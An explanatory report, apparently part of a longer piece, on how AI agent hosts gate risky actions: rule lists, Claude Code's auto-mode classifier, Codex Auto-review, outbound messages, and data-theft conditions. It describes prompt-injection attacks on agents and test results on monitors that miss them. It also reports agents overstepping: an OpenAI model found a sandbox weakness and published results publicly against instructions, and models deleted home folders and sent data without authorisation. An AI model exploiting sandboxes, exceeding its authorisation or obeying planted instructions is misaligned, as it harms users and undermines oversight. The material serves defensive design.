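An author can list the commands that may run and require approval for the rest, or list the dangerous ones and let the rest run. A command the author forgets needs approval under the first approach and runs under the second. In the worked example, no rule covers deleting the storage volume, so a host that asks about unlisted commands would show a prompt, while a host that runs them would delete the volume.

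Nobody can list every harmful command in advance, particularly when new tools appear and scripts can do anything, so a list of forbidden commands is always incomplete. If it omits a dangerous command, the gap has no visible effect until an agent runs that command. When a list of permitted commands omits a harmless one, the user sees an unnecessary prompt and can fix the problem by adding a rule.

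Kubernetes denies a request unless one of its authorisation modules approves it. For Codex, Mintlify's guide instead recommends starting with `allow` for most commands and adding restrictions as needed. A Codex `allow` rule lets the command run outside the sandbox, so this approach removes the protection that might otherwise make it tolerable.

Agents write commands in so many variations that a short list of permitted commands produces many approval prompts, and users may add broad rules to avoid the prompts. A few forbidden entries remain useful alongside a permitted list because they still apply when a user is tired or a permitted pattern is too broad.

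OpenAI's own network settings let Codex connect to a short list of approved internet domains, block a text-sharing site on a second list, and require approval for any domain on neither. For commands and other requests that cross the sandbox boundary, OpenAI uses rules to allow common harmless ones and a reviewing model to examine others, so the author of the rules doesn't have to foresee every case.

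## How do systems judge a command whose risk depends on its target?

Under a rule list, the same command text always gets the same result, whatever its target. The command `git push origin --delete NAME` deletes a branch from a shared server, and whether that is harmless depends almost entirely on the branch. The table shows the command applied to four invented branches.

| Branch | Who made it | Who else uses it | Other copies | Effect of deleting it |
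|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tmp-check` | The agent, an hour ago | Nobody | None | None that matters |
| `old-login` | The user | Nobody | On the user's laptop | The user can restore it |
| `payments` | A colleague | Four people | Perhaps on their computers | Colleagues may lose work |
| `production` | The team | The live service | On several computers | The next update of the service may fail |

A database migration, a script that changes a database's structure, can be hard to judge because the command may not name its target. The standard migration command in the web framework Django, `python manage.py migrate`, runs on whichever database is named in a settings file, so the same command can alter a disposable test copy or the records of paying customers.

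To judge such a command, a host needs to know whether the target belongs to a live service, who owns it, who else depends on it, whether a backup exists, and what the user asked for. The host can look up some of these facts, take others from the session's history or an administrator's settings, and guess the rest from names. Guessing is risky. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. That job could have belonged to somebody else.

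### Claude Code's auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, makes these judgments by reviewing calls in place of the user. Anthropic launched the mode in March 2026 as an option for people tired of prompts, when users were accepting 93% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an acceptance rate of 97% and says the mode became the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans on 14 August.

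By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan. When a script runs Claude Code unattended, it starts in manual mode, where a call that needs approval fails unless a rule or another program approves it.

Many calls never reach the classifier. Claude Code works through a fixed order and stops at the first step that applies:

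1. If one of the user's own rules covers the call, that rule normally decides whether Claude Code runs it, refuses it or asks.
2. If the call only reads something, or edits a file in the working folder, it runs. Edits to certain protected files go to the classifier, and the first read outside the working folder prompts the user.
3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and the launch of subagents, which are further agents that take on part of the task.

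Claude Code makes an exception to this order for commands it recognises as attempts to erase the whole disk or the user's home folder. The classifier normally doesn't review them, and no allow rule can approve them.

At step 1, a rule that allows every command starting with `python` could let arbitrary code bypass the classifier. Auto mode therefore suspends rules this broad but keeps narrow ones, such as a rule for `npm test`. Even a narrow rule can let through a destructive argument, so Anthropic also lets users suspend all allow rules for the shell, though every shell command must then wait for the classifier.

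### Where the trust boundary lies

When checking whether a call sends data outside, the classifier by default treats only the working folder and the project's configured remote repositories as internal. It classifies any remote the agent adds during the session as external, so the agent can't widen the boundary for itself.

An organisation can add its own code repositories, storage, domains and services to the list, describing them in ordinary sentences as it would to a new engineer. Other entries name sensitive targets. Until these are filled in, the classifier uses rough guesses, such as treating any machine or namespace with `prod` in its name as production. That guess would miss a production server called `atlas`, so such servers are worth listing explicitly.

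Listing a destination as trusted only determines where the agent may send data. If a company lists a storage bucket as trusted, the agent can upload files there, but the rules against mass deletion still apply to the bucket. The system therefore judges external reach separately from reversibility.

The classifier doesn't read these settings from the project's own files. Otherwise, anyone who contributed to a repository could add an entry declaring their own server trusted.

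### Block rules and exceptions

The March version had more than twenty block rules, which Anthropic sorted into four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroying or leaking data | Force-pushing over history; mass deletion of cloud storage; sending internal data outside |
| Weakening security | Turning off logging; changing the agent's own permissions |
| Crossing trust boundaries | Running code from an outside repository; searching for usable passwords |
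| Bypassing review or affecting others | Deploying to production; changing jobs that the agent didn't create |

A short list of exceptions covers harmless actions that would otherwise match a rule. The agent may install packages that the project already declares, use credentials in standard ways, and push to the branch it is working on.

The classifier is instructed to judge an action by what it would do, regardless of how the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. It also treats commands joined by `&&` as one action, whereas Codex's rules split them up.

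Many current rules depend on the command's target. The table compares related actions under the defaults in Anthropic's November documentation. A user can lift most of the blocks with a specific enough request.

| Action | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting jobs on a cluster | The exact jobs Claude created in this session | A selection that also catches other users' jobs |
| Pushing ordinary code | Any branch of the current repository, except one whose name suggests a release | Another organisation's repository that the user hasn't named |
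| Rewording the latest commit | A commit Claude made in this session and hasn't pushed | A commit that somebody made before the session |
| Sending data | A service the organisation has listed as trusted | An unknown outside service, if the data is sensitive |

The session's history is evidence of ownership. If Claude created a job ten minutes ago, nobody else is likely to depend on it. This evidence lasts only for that session, so in a new one Claude would need other grounds for deleting the same job.

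One rule has also become more lenient. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes the defaults at launch, which blocked any push to a repository's default branch because such a push bypasses review by colleagues. The November defaults allow it, though the server can still reject the push if the team has protected the branch. Users who want to approve each push can add a rule that prompts them, but the rule matches the start of the command, so a push written as `git -C FOLDER push` would not trigger it.

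Some commands should be blocked until their target is known. If a command such as `rm -rf "$DIR"` names its target through a variable whose value doesn't appear in the conversation, the classifier blocks it, and Claude can try again with the folder's actual path. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 tried to redefine `$HOME`, the variable for the user's home folder, as a temporary folder and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Most occurred with both the sandbox and Auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart to the classifier, switched off.

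### What the classifier can't see

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups, and the project's standing instructions to Claude. Claude Code removes the agent's own prose, so the classifier can't be swayed by the agent's explanations. For example, an agent that has talked itself into deleting a branch might argue convincingly that the branch is its own. Claude Code also removes the results of tool calls, which can contain instructions planted by an attacker.

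The drawback is that tool results often contain the facts about the target. If the agent deletes job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the identifier in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this drawback in exchange for the protection.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made it worse on a set of real overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help went further than the user had authorised. When it saw only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

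In later versions, Claude Code itself runs `git status` before a command that could discard uncommitted work, such as `git reset --hard`. It reports to the classifier whether there is any uncommitted work, so the classifier doesn't depend on the agent's account.

The classifier also considers whether a push goes to a public, private or trusted destination, because sending code to a team's private repository may be routine, while sending the same code to a public one may be a leak. It assumes that a repository is private unless the host and name suggest otherwise, or unless something it can read in the conversation, such as a user message, shows that the repository is public. If the agent looks up the repository's visibility, the classifier doesn't see the answer, because Claude Code removes tool results from the requests it sends to the classifier.

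### How it reads the user's consent

Under the classifier's instructions, anything the agent decides for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it doesn't authorise a change. A request to clean up old branches doesn't authorise deleting them in bulk from the server, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

The current rules have an order of precedence, which Anthropic sets out in its configuration guide:

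- A hard block applies whatever the user says. The built-in one covers leaking data.
- A soft block applies unless an exception matches or the user has clearly asked for the action.
- A listed exception overrides a soft block.
- A message that describes the exact action also overrides a soft block.

An instruction authorises a force-push only if it specifies both the operation and the branch, as "force-push this branch" does. "Clean up the repo" specifies neither, and "you can force-push" leaves out the branch. An approval normally covers one action, so the agent can't treat permission to overwrite one branch as permission to overwrite the next.

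Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployments until that person lifts the restriction, even if Claude concludes that the review has happened. But Claude Code keeps the restriction only in the transcript, so it can be lost when Claude Code condenses the transcript during a long session. Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule.

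Subagents make it harder to tell what the user authorised, because their instructions come from the main agent. A classifier that saw only the subagent's conversation would treat those instructions as the user's and the whole task as authorised. Claude Code therefore has the classifier check the task before the subagent starts, when the user's original request is available for comparison. The classifier checks again when the subagent finishes, in case something the subagent read caused it to depart from the task.

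### Two stages and three test sets

The classifier decides in two stages to save time and computation. In the first, it is instructed to block when in doubt and outputs only yes or no. Most calls pass this stage, but if one is flagged, the model receives the same material again and reasons about the case before deciding.

Anthropic tested the March version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three sets of actions.

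| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000 calls, but it reverses some correct blocks. The number of artificial leaks allowed rises from 18 to 57.

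The 17% is the most important of these figures for accidents, and also the least certain. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude mistakes that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and to choose what the classifier receives, so the classifier could well miss a larger share of new cases.

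In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly, as with "Clean up the PR". It could also treat the user's approval of a similar, earlier action as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm. The later requirement that users name both the action and its target addresses this error directly. Anthropic's August results come from different tests, so they don't show how much the requirement helped.

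False alarms disrupt the user less here than they would with prompts. When the classifier blocks a call, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job, often without involving the user. A host that interrupts a person for each false alarm would need to raise far fewer of them. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting.

### Classifier against human reviewers

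Anthropic describes a 17% miss rate as a large improvement for someone who had switched off all permission prompts and arguably a step backwards for someone who reads each one carefully. It justifies changing the default by claiming that few people read carefully. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run, whatever the tester chose.

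| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, compared with 89% for the classifier. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

The gap is so wide that the direction of the result is hard to doubt for this kind of danger, but its size may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own to lose and no colleagues to answer to. The commands were also plainly dangerous, whereas the classifier is known to be weak when it is unclear whether an action falls within what the user asked for. The person who gave the instruction is better placed to judge that, if they are still paying attention. Users do pay attention in some circumstances, since they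 reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts.

A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in all sessions.

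The classifier missed fewer attacks after Anthropic gave it more context. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had given Anthropic a set of artificial attacks that the classifier had missed. Anthropic responded mainly by adding information about the classifier's surroundings, including repository visibility and the state of Git. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across those attacks and a second set that Anthropic never received. Because Anthropic added several kinds of information and new data-handling rules together, the result doesn't show which of them helped.

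### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex first uses a sandbox to determine which actions need approval. The agent can normally read files, edit the project and run commands inside the sandbox without asking, but it needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. In Auto-review, a second Codex agent decides on these requests instead of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue for a separate reviewer because the main agent is trained to finish its task and may treat an approval step as an obstacle.

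The reviewer rates the risk of each request and judges how clearly the user authorised it. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood in May 2026, the rating leads to one of these outcomes:

| Risk | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | Runs if the policy allows it |
| High | Runs only with enough authorisation from the user and no rule against it |
| Critical | Refused |

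If the reviewer rates deleting the shared `payments` branch as high risk, it should refuse when the user has only asked for a tidier repository, but it can allow the deletion when the user has named the branch and asked for it to be deleted. If an action is rated critical, no request from the user is enough to get it approved. The risk rating therefore strongly affects how much the user's consent counts, and the reviewer has to infer both the risk and the consent from the same conversation.

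The Codex reviewer and Claude Code's classifier also receive different evidence. OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that the Codex reviewer gets the tool results and the agent's visible messages along with the user's words and the proposed action. It can also run read-only checks, though it seldom does. So if the agent has just listed the contributors to a branch, the reviewer can use the list. But it is also exposed to persuasive or hostile text that Claude Code removes. Neither company has published a test of both designs with the same model and cases, which would show whether the extra evidence is worth the exposure.

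After a refusal, the user can approve one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer with the user's approval attached, but the reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

Auto-review examines only actions that would otherwise need approval. An agent could delete the only copy of a file in the project folder without leaving the sandbox, so the deletion would never be reviewed. Codex keeps the project's Git folder read-only so that the agent can't destroy the saved history from inside the sandbox, but this doesn't protect uncommitted files. Claude Code also allows edits in the working folder, but its classifier has a rule against irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session.

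### What OpenAI measured

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. The other 720 needed review, and under manual approval each would have meant an interruption. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found another way forward, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

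They also report how the reviewer, running on GPT-5.4 Thinking, performed on several test sets.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests from OpenAI's internal use | 99.1% approved |
| Artificial overeager actions | 90.3% refused |
| Artificial prompt injections, in which planted text leads the agent to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% refused |
| The same, with destructive deletions and data tampering included | 90.2% refused |

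The approval rate measures convenience, because OpenAI tested the reviewer only on requests that users had approved. A reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%. Some of the 0.9% it refused may have been dangerous requests that users approved too readily.

The fall from 99.3% to 90.2% is reported in a footnote but deserves more attention, because deletion is one of the main actions a reviewer is meant to stop. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer mostly let these cases through because it rated them as not serious enough, and researchers often agreed. If so, part of the apparent miss rate reflects disagreement about severity, and the score depends on who labelled the cases.

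OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions and Anthropic's missed 17%, but these figures don't show which reviewer is better. OpenAI used artificial cases, while Anthropic used cases from real sessions. Each company also tested its own product and decided for itself what counted as overeager.

In the one direct comparison, which Anthropic commissioned and published, Trajectory Labs tested both products on 72 prompt-injection scenarios in July 2026. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Much of that difference came from the underlying models, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against recent Claude models even with no classifier. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate was 19.03% with full access and no review, compared with 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI had released a newer version by the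 time Anthropic published the results.

The two companies also chose different defaults. In OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, approval requests still went to the user unless someone turned on Auto-review, although most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI already had it on.

### Fixed labels with a model for the uncertain cases

Microsoft's Magentic-UI (2025) is a research prototype of an agent that works alongside its user. Its developers mark each tool as always, never or sometimes needing approval, and a model judges only the calls to tools in the last group. Scrolling a page never needs approval, for example, but clicking a button could open a menu or submit an order, so the model judges each click.

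The design leaves the model out of decisions that a person can make once for all of a tool's calls. It also limits the harm when the model is wrong, because the model cannot remove the prompt from a tool marked "always". But it works well only if the developer puts the right tools in the middle group. A shell tool marked "never" would run every command without a prompt, and one marked "always" would bring back the prompts the design was meant to reduce.

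Claude Code similarly has some checks that don't depend on its classifier. A tool's developer can mark it as requiring the user's participation, and Claude Code then prompts the user even if a rule allows the call. An organisation can also write deny rules, which apply before the classifier and in every mode. It needs deny rules for absolute limits, because an individual developer can override its soft blocks with a personal exception.

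### The objection that models aren't deterministic

Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, remains unconvinced by AI-based protection against prompt injection because a model can give different answers to the same question. He would rather run coding agents in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. He also pointed out that Claude Code's classifier makes an exception for installing packages that a project already declares. If the project doesn't fix their exact versions, the agent may install a release that an attacker has tampered with. Users of the LiteLLM package faced an attack of this kind on the day auto mode launched.

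Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI found in their own tests that people and programs could mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect systems of this kind ever to give deterministic guarantees. They argue that Auto-review gives up determinism to make finer distinctions. A network rule can allow or block a connection to a code server, but it can't distinguish the user's abandoned branch from a colleague's active one on the same server. A more detailed fixed rule could do so only if somebody kept an up-to-date record of who owned each branch.

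They also argue that strict rules lead people to bypass them. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own users had allowed every command beginning with `python`, and one had permanently allowed a command that starts Codex without any protection. A sandbox gives no protection once users switch it off, but this is an argument against sandboxes that are too narrow for ordinary work more than against sandboxes in general.

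A host can use both a sandbox and a model. The sandbox limits the damage from a mistaken approval, and the model can judge requests that have to leave the sandbox. Codex is designed to work this way, and Claude Code lets users combine its sandbox with auto mode. Willison's objection then applies most strongly to actions that have to reach outside the sandbox, such as a migration on a production database. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves in such cases.

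## Why are messages, posts and form submissions a class of their own?

Messages, posts and submitted forms are outbound actions, which carry information or a commitment from the user to other people. A sandbox can contain a mistaken deletion, and a saved copy can often reverse one, but neither helps after an agent has emailed a customer.

People can't unlearn a message they have read. They may also act on it, and withdrawing the message doesn't undo what they have done, a problem Trofimov and Novikov call phantom compensation. An agent that sends a message is acting in the user's name, so a customer who gets a wrong price from a company's address will hold the company to it, even if an agent wrote the email. Some outbound actions also bind the user, as when an agent places an order, files an application or accepts a website's terms.

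### Deleting, recalling and delaying

Deleting a post removes it from one website but leaves the copies people have saved and the emails the site sent to subscribers. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put deliberate delivery to outsiders in R4, their irreversible class, even when the sender can delete the stored message.

Deletion may achieve little, as a case in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows. OpenAI was testing an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for adjusting the learning rate during training. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but under the benchmark's own instructions, participants submit results by opening a pull request on GitHub. The model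 followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then publishing the result in the public repository.

OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record submissions cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the same benchmark. The harm was probably small, since the secret was only a training method, but closing the pull request didn't make the method secret again.

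The text that misled the model was the benchmark's own instructions, not something an attacker had planted. OpenAI's guide *Computer use* tells developers to treat web pages, emails and other third-party content as untrusted, and to count only the user's direct instructions as permission. Under that rule, the benchmark's instructions on how to submit a result didn't authorise the model to submit one.

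Recalling an email is also an attempt at repair, because the sender is asking the recipient's mail system to remove a message that has already arrived. This works only if that system carries out the request, and the recipient may have read the message by then.

"Undo send" works because the message hasn't left yet. The mail program waits briefly after the user presses send, and pressing undo during that time cancels the transmission. An agent's host could use the same delay to keep a message reversible, but a few seconds help only if somebody is watching. An agent that writes forty emails overnight would need a queue that holds them until morning, which wouldn't work for an urgent reply.

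When an agent writes a draft, nothing is sent until a person acts. ChatGPT can draft an email in a separate block of the conversation, where the user can edit it and, since June 2026, send it without leaving the chat, according to Digital Trends' *You can now send emails directly from ChatGPT on the web*. Drafts suit emails better than most agent actions because the user can check the recipient and see nearly everything the recipient will see, including the wording and attachments. Someone reading a shell command may have no idea what it will do. As with other prompts, a user with thirty drafts to approve may stop reading them.

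### A scale of audience

How much a user can repair after a mistake depends largely on who received the information. The table lists audiences from narrowest to widest and shows where five actions fall among them.

| Audience | Action | What could widen the audience | What remains after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user alone | Saving a draft email | A mailbox shared with others | Nothing, if nobody else opened it |
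| A team | Commenting on an internal document | Guests from outside; automatic notifications | What colleagues read, and the copies in their inboxes |
| A named outsider | Emailing a customer | A wrong address; forwarding | The customer's copy |
| A named outsider, sometimes the public | Submitting a form | A site that publishes entries or passes them on | The organisation's record, and any obligation |
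| The public | Pushing code to a public repository | Nothing, as it is already open to all | Copies that others have downloaded or built on |

The further a message goes outside a company, the fewer ways there are to repair a mistake. Inside the company, an administrator can usually delete a comment, and the user can ask colleagues to disregard it. A customer may agree to ignore an email but doesn't have to. After a public post, the user doesn't know whom to ask to disregard it.

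The scale measures reach, not severity. Sending a list of salaries to one colleague can do far more damage than publicly posting a spelling correction, so a host also has to consider the content. The word "draft" can also be misleading, because a draft pull request in a public repository is already public.

A small error can move an action several steps along the scale. AI Sprint, a newsletter, published one user's unconfirmed account of asking ChatGPT agent, a browsing agent that OpenAI launched in July 2025, to find credit card details in his inbox and email them back to him. He writes that the agent changed one letter of his address, a G to a Q, and sent the details to a stranger before he could step in. If so, a single changed character in the call turned a message to the user into a disclosure to an outsider. A host can catch this kind of mistake without a model by comparing the address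 with the user's own and with the user's contacts, and asking about any new address.

Forms can also disclose information before they are submitted, because a page's scripts can transmit text as it is typed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) names the risk that an agent types personal information into an online form when the user didn't expect to share it. If the page transmits that information immediately, a confirmation at the submit button can still prevent an order or application, but it comes too late to keep the information private.

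### Changes that notify people automatically

Some actions reach people the agent never wrote to, as when editing a shared task emails everyone who follows it. Waghmare and Sufi classify such a call by the edit rather than the notification. This is a convention, and they acknowledge that its boundary needs clearer guidance.

The convention is practical because shared software notifies somebody about most changes. If each notification counted as a disclosure, nearly every shared edit would fall in R4, the agent would have to ask about all of them, and the class would no longer single out the actions that matter. However, Waghmare and Sufi's own test for exact restoration requires that nobody outside has seen the changed state. A change fails that test if a notification email quotes the new text to an outsider, just as it would if the agent had sent the email itself.

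Checking who will be notified settles many of these cases. If only teammates follow the task and the email reports a new due date, another edit can correct a mistake. If a client follows it and the email quotes a comment about the client's unpaid bills, the agent has in effect written to the client. A host that can look up the followers could treat the due-date change as an ordinary edit and the comment as a message. Some tools also let the caller make a change without notifying anyone, which avoids the problem when nobody needs to know.

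According to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*, the company's Work agent asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, including when it creates a calendar event or accepts an invitation. The agent therefore doesn't have to determine which changes might trigger a notification, but it also asks about edits that notify nobody.

### How reading can disclose

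An agent can also send information out while appearing only to read, because the address in a web request can carry data. If an attacker plants text that gets an agent to request an image from an address ending in the user's password, the attacker can then read the password in the server's logs.

Willison reports in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated such an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding environment. PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page that looked like a technical guide. Gemini, the model in Antigravity, followed the instructions, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out by browsing to a malicious site. The agent sent no email and published no post, so a host that prompts only before messages and posts would have allowed the visit.

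OpenAI restricted network access from ChatGPT agent's command line to reduce the risk from planted instructions. At launch, the agent could run code and analyse data there, but it could only make GET requests for images, certain datasets (such as common government ones) and associated information. The limits on what the agent could fetch matter more here than the restriction to GET.

### Three conditions for data theft

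Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- The agent has access to private data.
- The agent reads untrusted content, meaning anything an attacker could have written.
- The agent can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry data.

The attack works because language models follow instructions in whatever they read and can't reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's. In Willison's example, a stranger emails the user's assistant and claims that the user wants password-reset messages forwarded to a new address and then deleted. A tool that can read and forward email meets all three conditions by itself. GitHub's MCP server also met them, because it could read public issues that anyone can file, read private repositories and create pull requests.

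More often the conditions come from different tools. Model Context Protocol describes a demonstration in which researchers put a malicious instruction in the description of a Google Calendar event. A calendar server brought the text into the session, and a separate tool that ran code gave the agent a way to act on it. Neither tool's label could have revealed the danger. `openWorldHint` can mark a tool as reaching outside, but it can't show what private data another tool has already read. Reach therefore depends on the whole session, and a host has to track what the agent has read to judge what it may send.

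Removing any one condition prevents the theft. Private data is usually the reason for using the agent, and almost any email or web page counts as untrusted content, so the agent's ability to send data out is often the easiest condition to remove. Willison notes that vendors usually fixed reported attacks this way, but can't do so for users who combine tools from different sources themselves.

The three conditions describe theft, but data can leak by accident when fewer of them are present. An agent with private data and a way to send it can attach the wrong customer's file to an email without any attacker involved.

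Willison also argues that products claiming to detect 95% of attacks aren't good enough for security. Newer models resist attacks far better than those he was writing about, but some attacks still succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an outside test by Gray Swan, which develops tools for attacking AI systems. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

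OpenAI also tested dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and follow up on work by text message, email and Slack. These agents meet all three conditions in their normal work. OpenAI sent them 50,000 simulated emails over 100 runs, including 16,600 attacks, and recorded no successful attacks. The result is encouraging, although OpenAI built both the agents and the attacks.

Long sessions create problems even without an attacker. In another test, OpenAI had dots work through a series of related tasks in the same environment, often with different limits for each task. It placed either five or ten tasks between the first and the last. The share of samples flagged for moderate overstepping, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, rose from 8.6% to 19.7%.

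### A rule that follows the session

A host can apply Willison's reasoning by becoming stricter as the session goes on. Model Context Protocol quotes a reader of his newsletter who suggested blocking or asking about every action that could carry data out once the agent has seen untrusted content. The stricter method in Waghmare and Sufi's replay, which they call a session guard, takes effect once the agent has read any data, not just untrusted content, so it can also catch accidental disclosures.

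In that replay of 2,158 recorded runs, the guard covered all 29 harmful calls that the researchers could identify, while the read/write rule covered 18. The guard also produced nine more prompts in harmless runs. Attackers achieved their goal in 18 other runs, but the researchers couldn't identify which call was responsible.

The whole gain depends on how web visits are classified. All 11 additional cases come from a simulated Slack workspace, where the read/write rule covered only three of 14 attacks. With web visits reclassified as ordinary reads, coverage fell back to 18. An earlier version of the scheme, which put every web visit in R4, also covered all 29, with 1,911 prompts in the harmless runs compared with the guard's 1,904. Treating a web visit as a possible disclosure therefore caught the additional attacks, and tracking the session may have avoided only about seven prompts.

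The net increase of nine prompts is also less representative than it looks, because 1,112 of the 1,209 harmless runs were customer-service tasks, where the two rules produced identical counts. In the 21 harmless Slack runs, prompts rose from 34 to 47, an increase of more than a third, while runs set in an office workspace had four fewer. A team whose agents often read the web while handling internal messages would probably see an increase closer to the one in the Slack runs.

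The guard skips the prompt for destinations on an approved list, but that list was empty in the replay, so any web address could trigger one. Adding trusted sites would reduce the number of prompts, but an attacker who can read what visitors send to one of those sites could then use it to extract data without a prompt.

### What vendors require before an agent sends

OpenAI has treated sending a message as a reason to ask the user first since Operator, its early browsing agent. The *Operator System Card* sorts actions by their potential for harm and how easily someone can reverse them, and lists sending emails among those that call for safeguards such as explicit confirmation. ChatGPT agent kept this rule and Operator's Watch Mode, which paused the agent on sensitive sites, such as a logged-in email account, whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. Watch Mode ensures that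 somebody is present, but that person may still react too slowly, as in the AI Sprint account.

OpenAI now trains its models to follow two confirmation policies, its own for high-risk actions and one that an application's developer can adjust. For companies, OpenAI's *Scale your team with workspace agents* advertises a setting that requires approval before an agent sends a message or updates a record. Claude Code's auto mode is stricter about one kind of outbound action, leaking data, which a built-in rule blocks whatever the user says.

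In OpenAI's tests, the models nearly always ask for confirmation before sending the most serious messages. ChatGPT agent asked before 99.9% of high-stakes communications and before 91.0% of all actions that needed confirmation. OpenAI considers the 91.0% figure too low because of flaws in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports similar scores for seven models, from GPT-5.2 Thinking to the GPT-5.6 family, with little change between generations. They score 0.98 to 1.00 for high-stakes communication and 0.91 to 0.94 for general confirmation. An everyday email to the wrong person may not count as high-stakes, so the lower range could be more relevant to ordinary office work.

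Agents do worse when the situation is designed to confuse them. For GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI tested models in realistic messaging, email and sales applications with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Each test was run with and without a confirmation policy in the model's instructions. The table shows how often two kinds of unwanted outcome occurred.

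| Model | Unauthorised outside communication, no policy | With policy | Data leaks, no policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.6% | 7.3% | 15.4% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.6% | 6.6% | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.9% | 8.4% | 14.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.99 for asking before high-stakes communication in the simpler test. In this one, it communicated with outsiders without authority 8.4% of the time, even with the policy. The figures don't conflict, because the two tests use different cases and measure different things. But an agent with a high confirmation score may still fail to recognise some messages it shouldn't send.

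The policy reduced unauthorised communication by roughly a third to a half in the three GPT-5.6 models. GPT-6 Astra started out much better, and the policy left its rate of data leaks almost unchanged. One possible reason is that a model can only ask about a disclosure if it notices that it is making one, which is easier when sending an email than when filling in a field or sharing a document.

Human testers found a similar weakness in an early version of dots, which needed to improve at handling sensitive disclosures and asking for confirmation. OpenAI revised the confirmation policy and repeated some of the scenarios. The revision corrected the problems in those scenarios, even when the user had told the agent never to ask permission.

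## When should spending by an agent need confirmation?

A purchase commits the user to an outside party, as an email can, but it also has a price that software can compare with a limit. Banks already make this comparison for people's payments. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out when a payment provider may skip its usual check on the payer, and its rules are exact enough to test on an agent's purchases.

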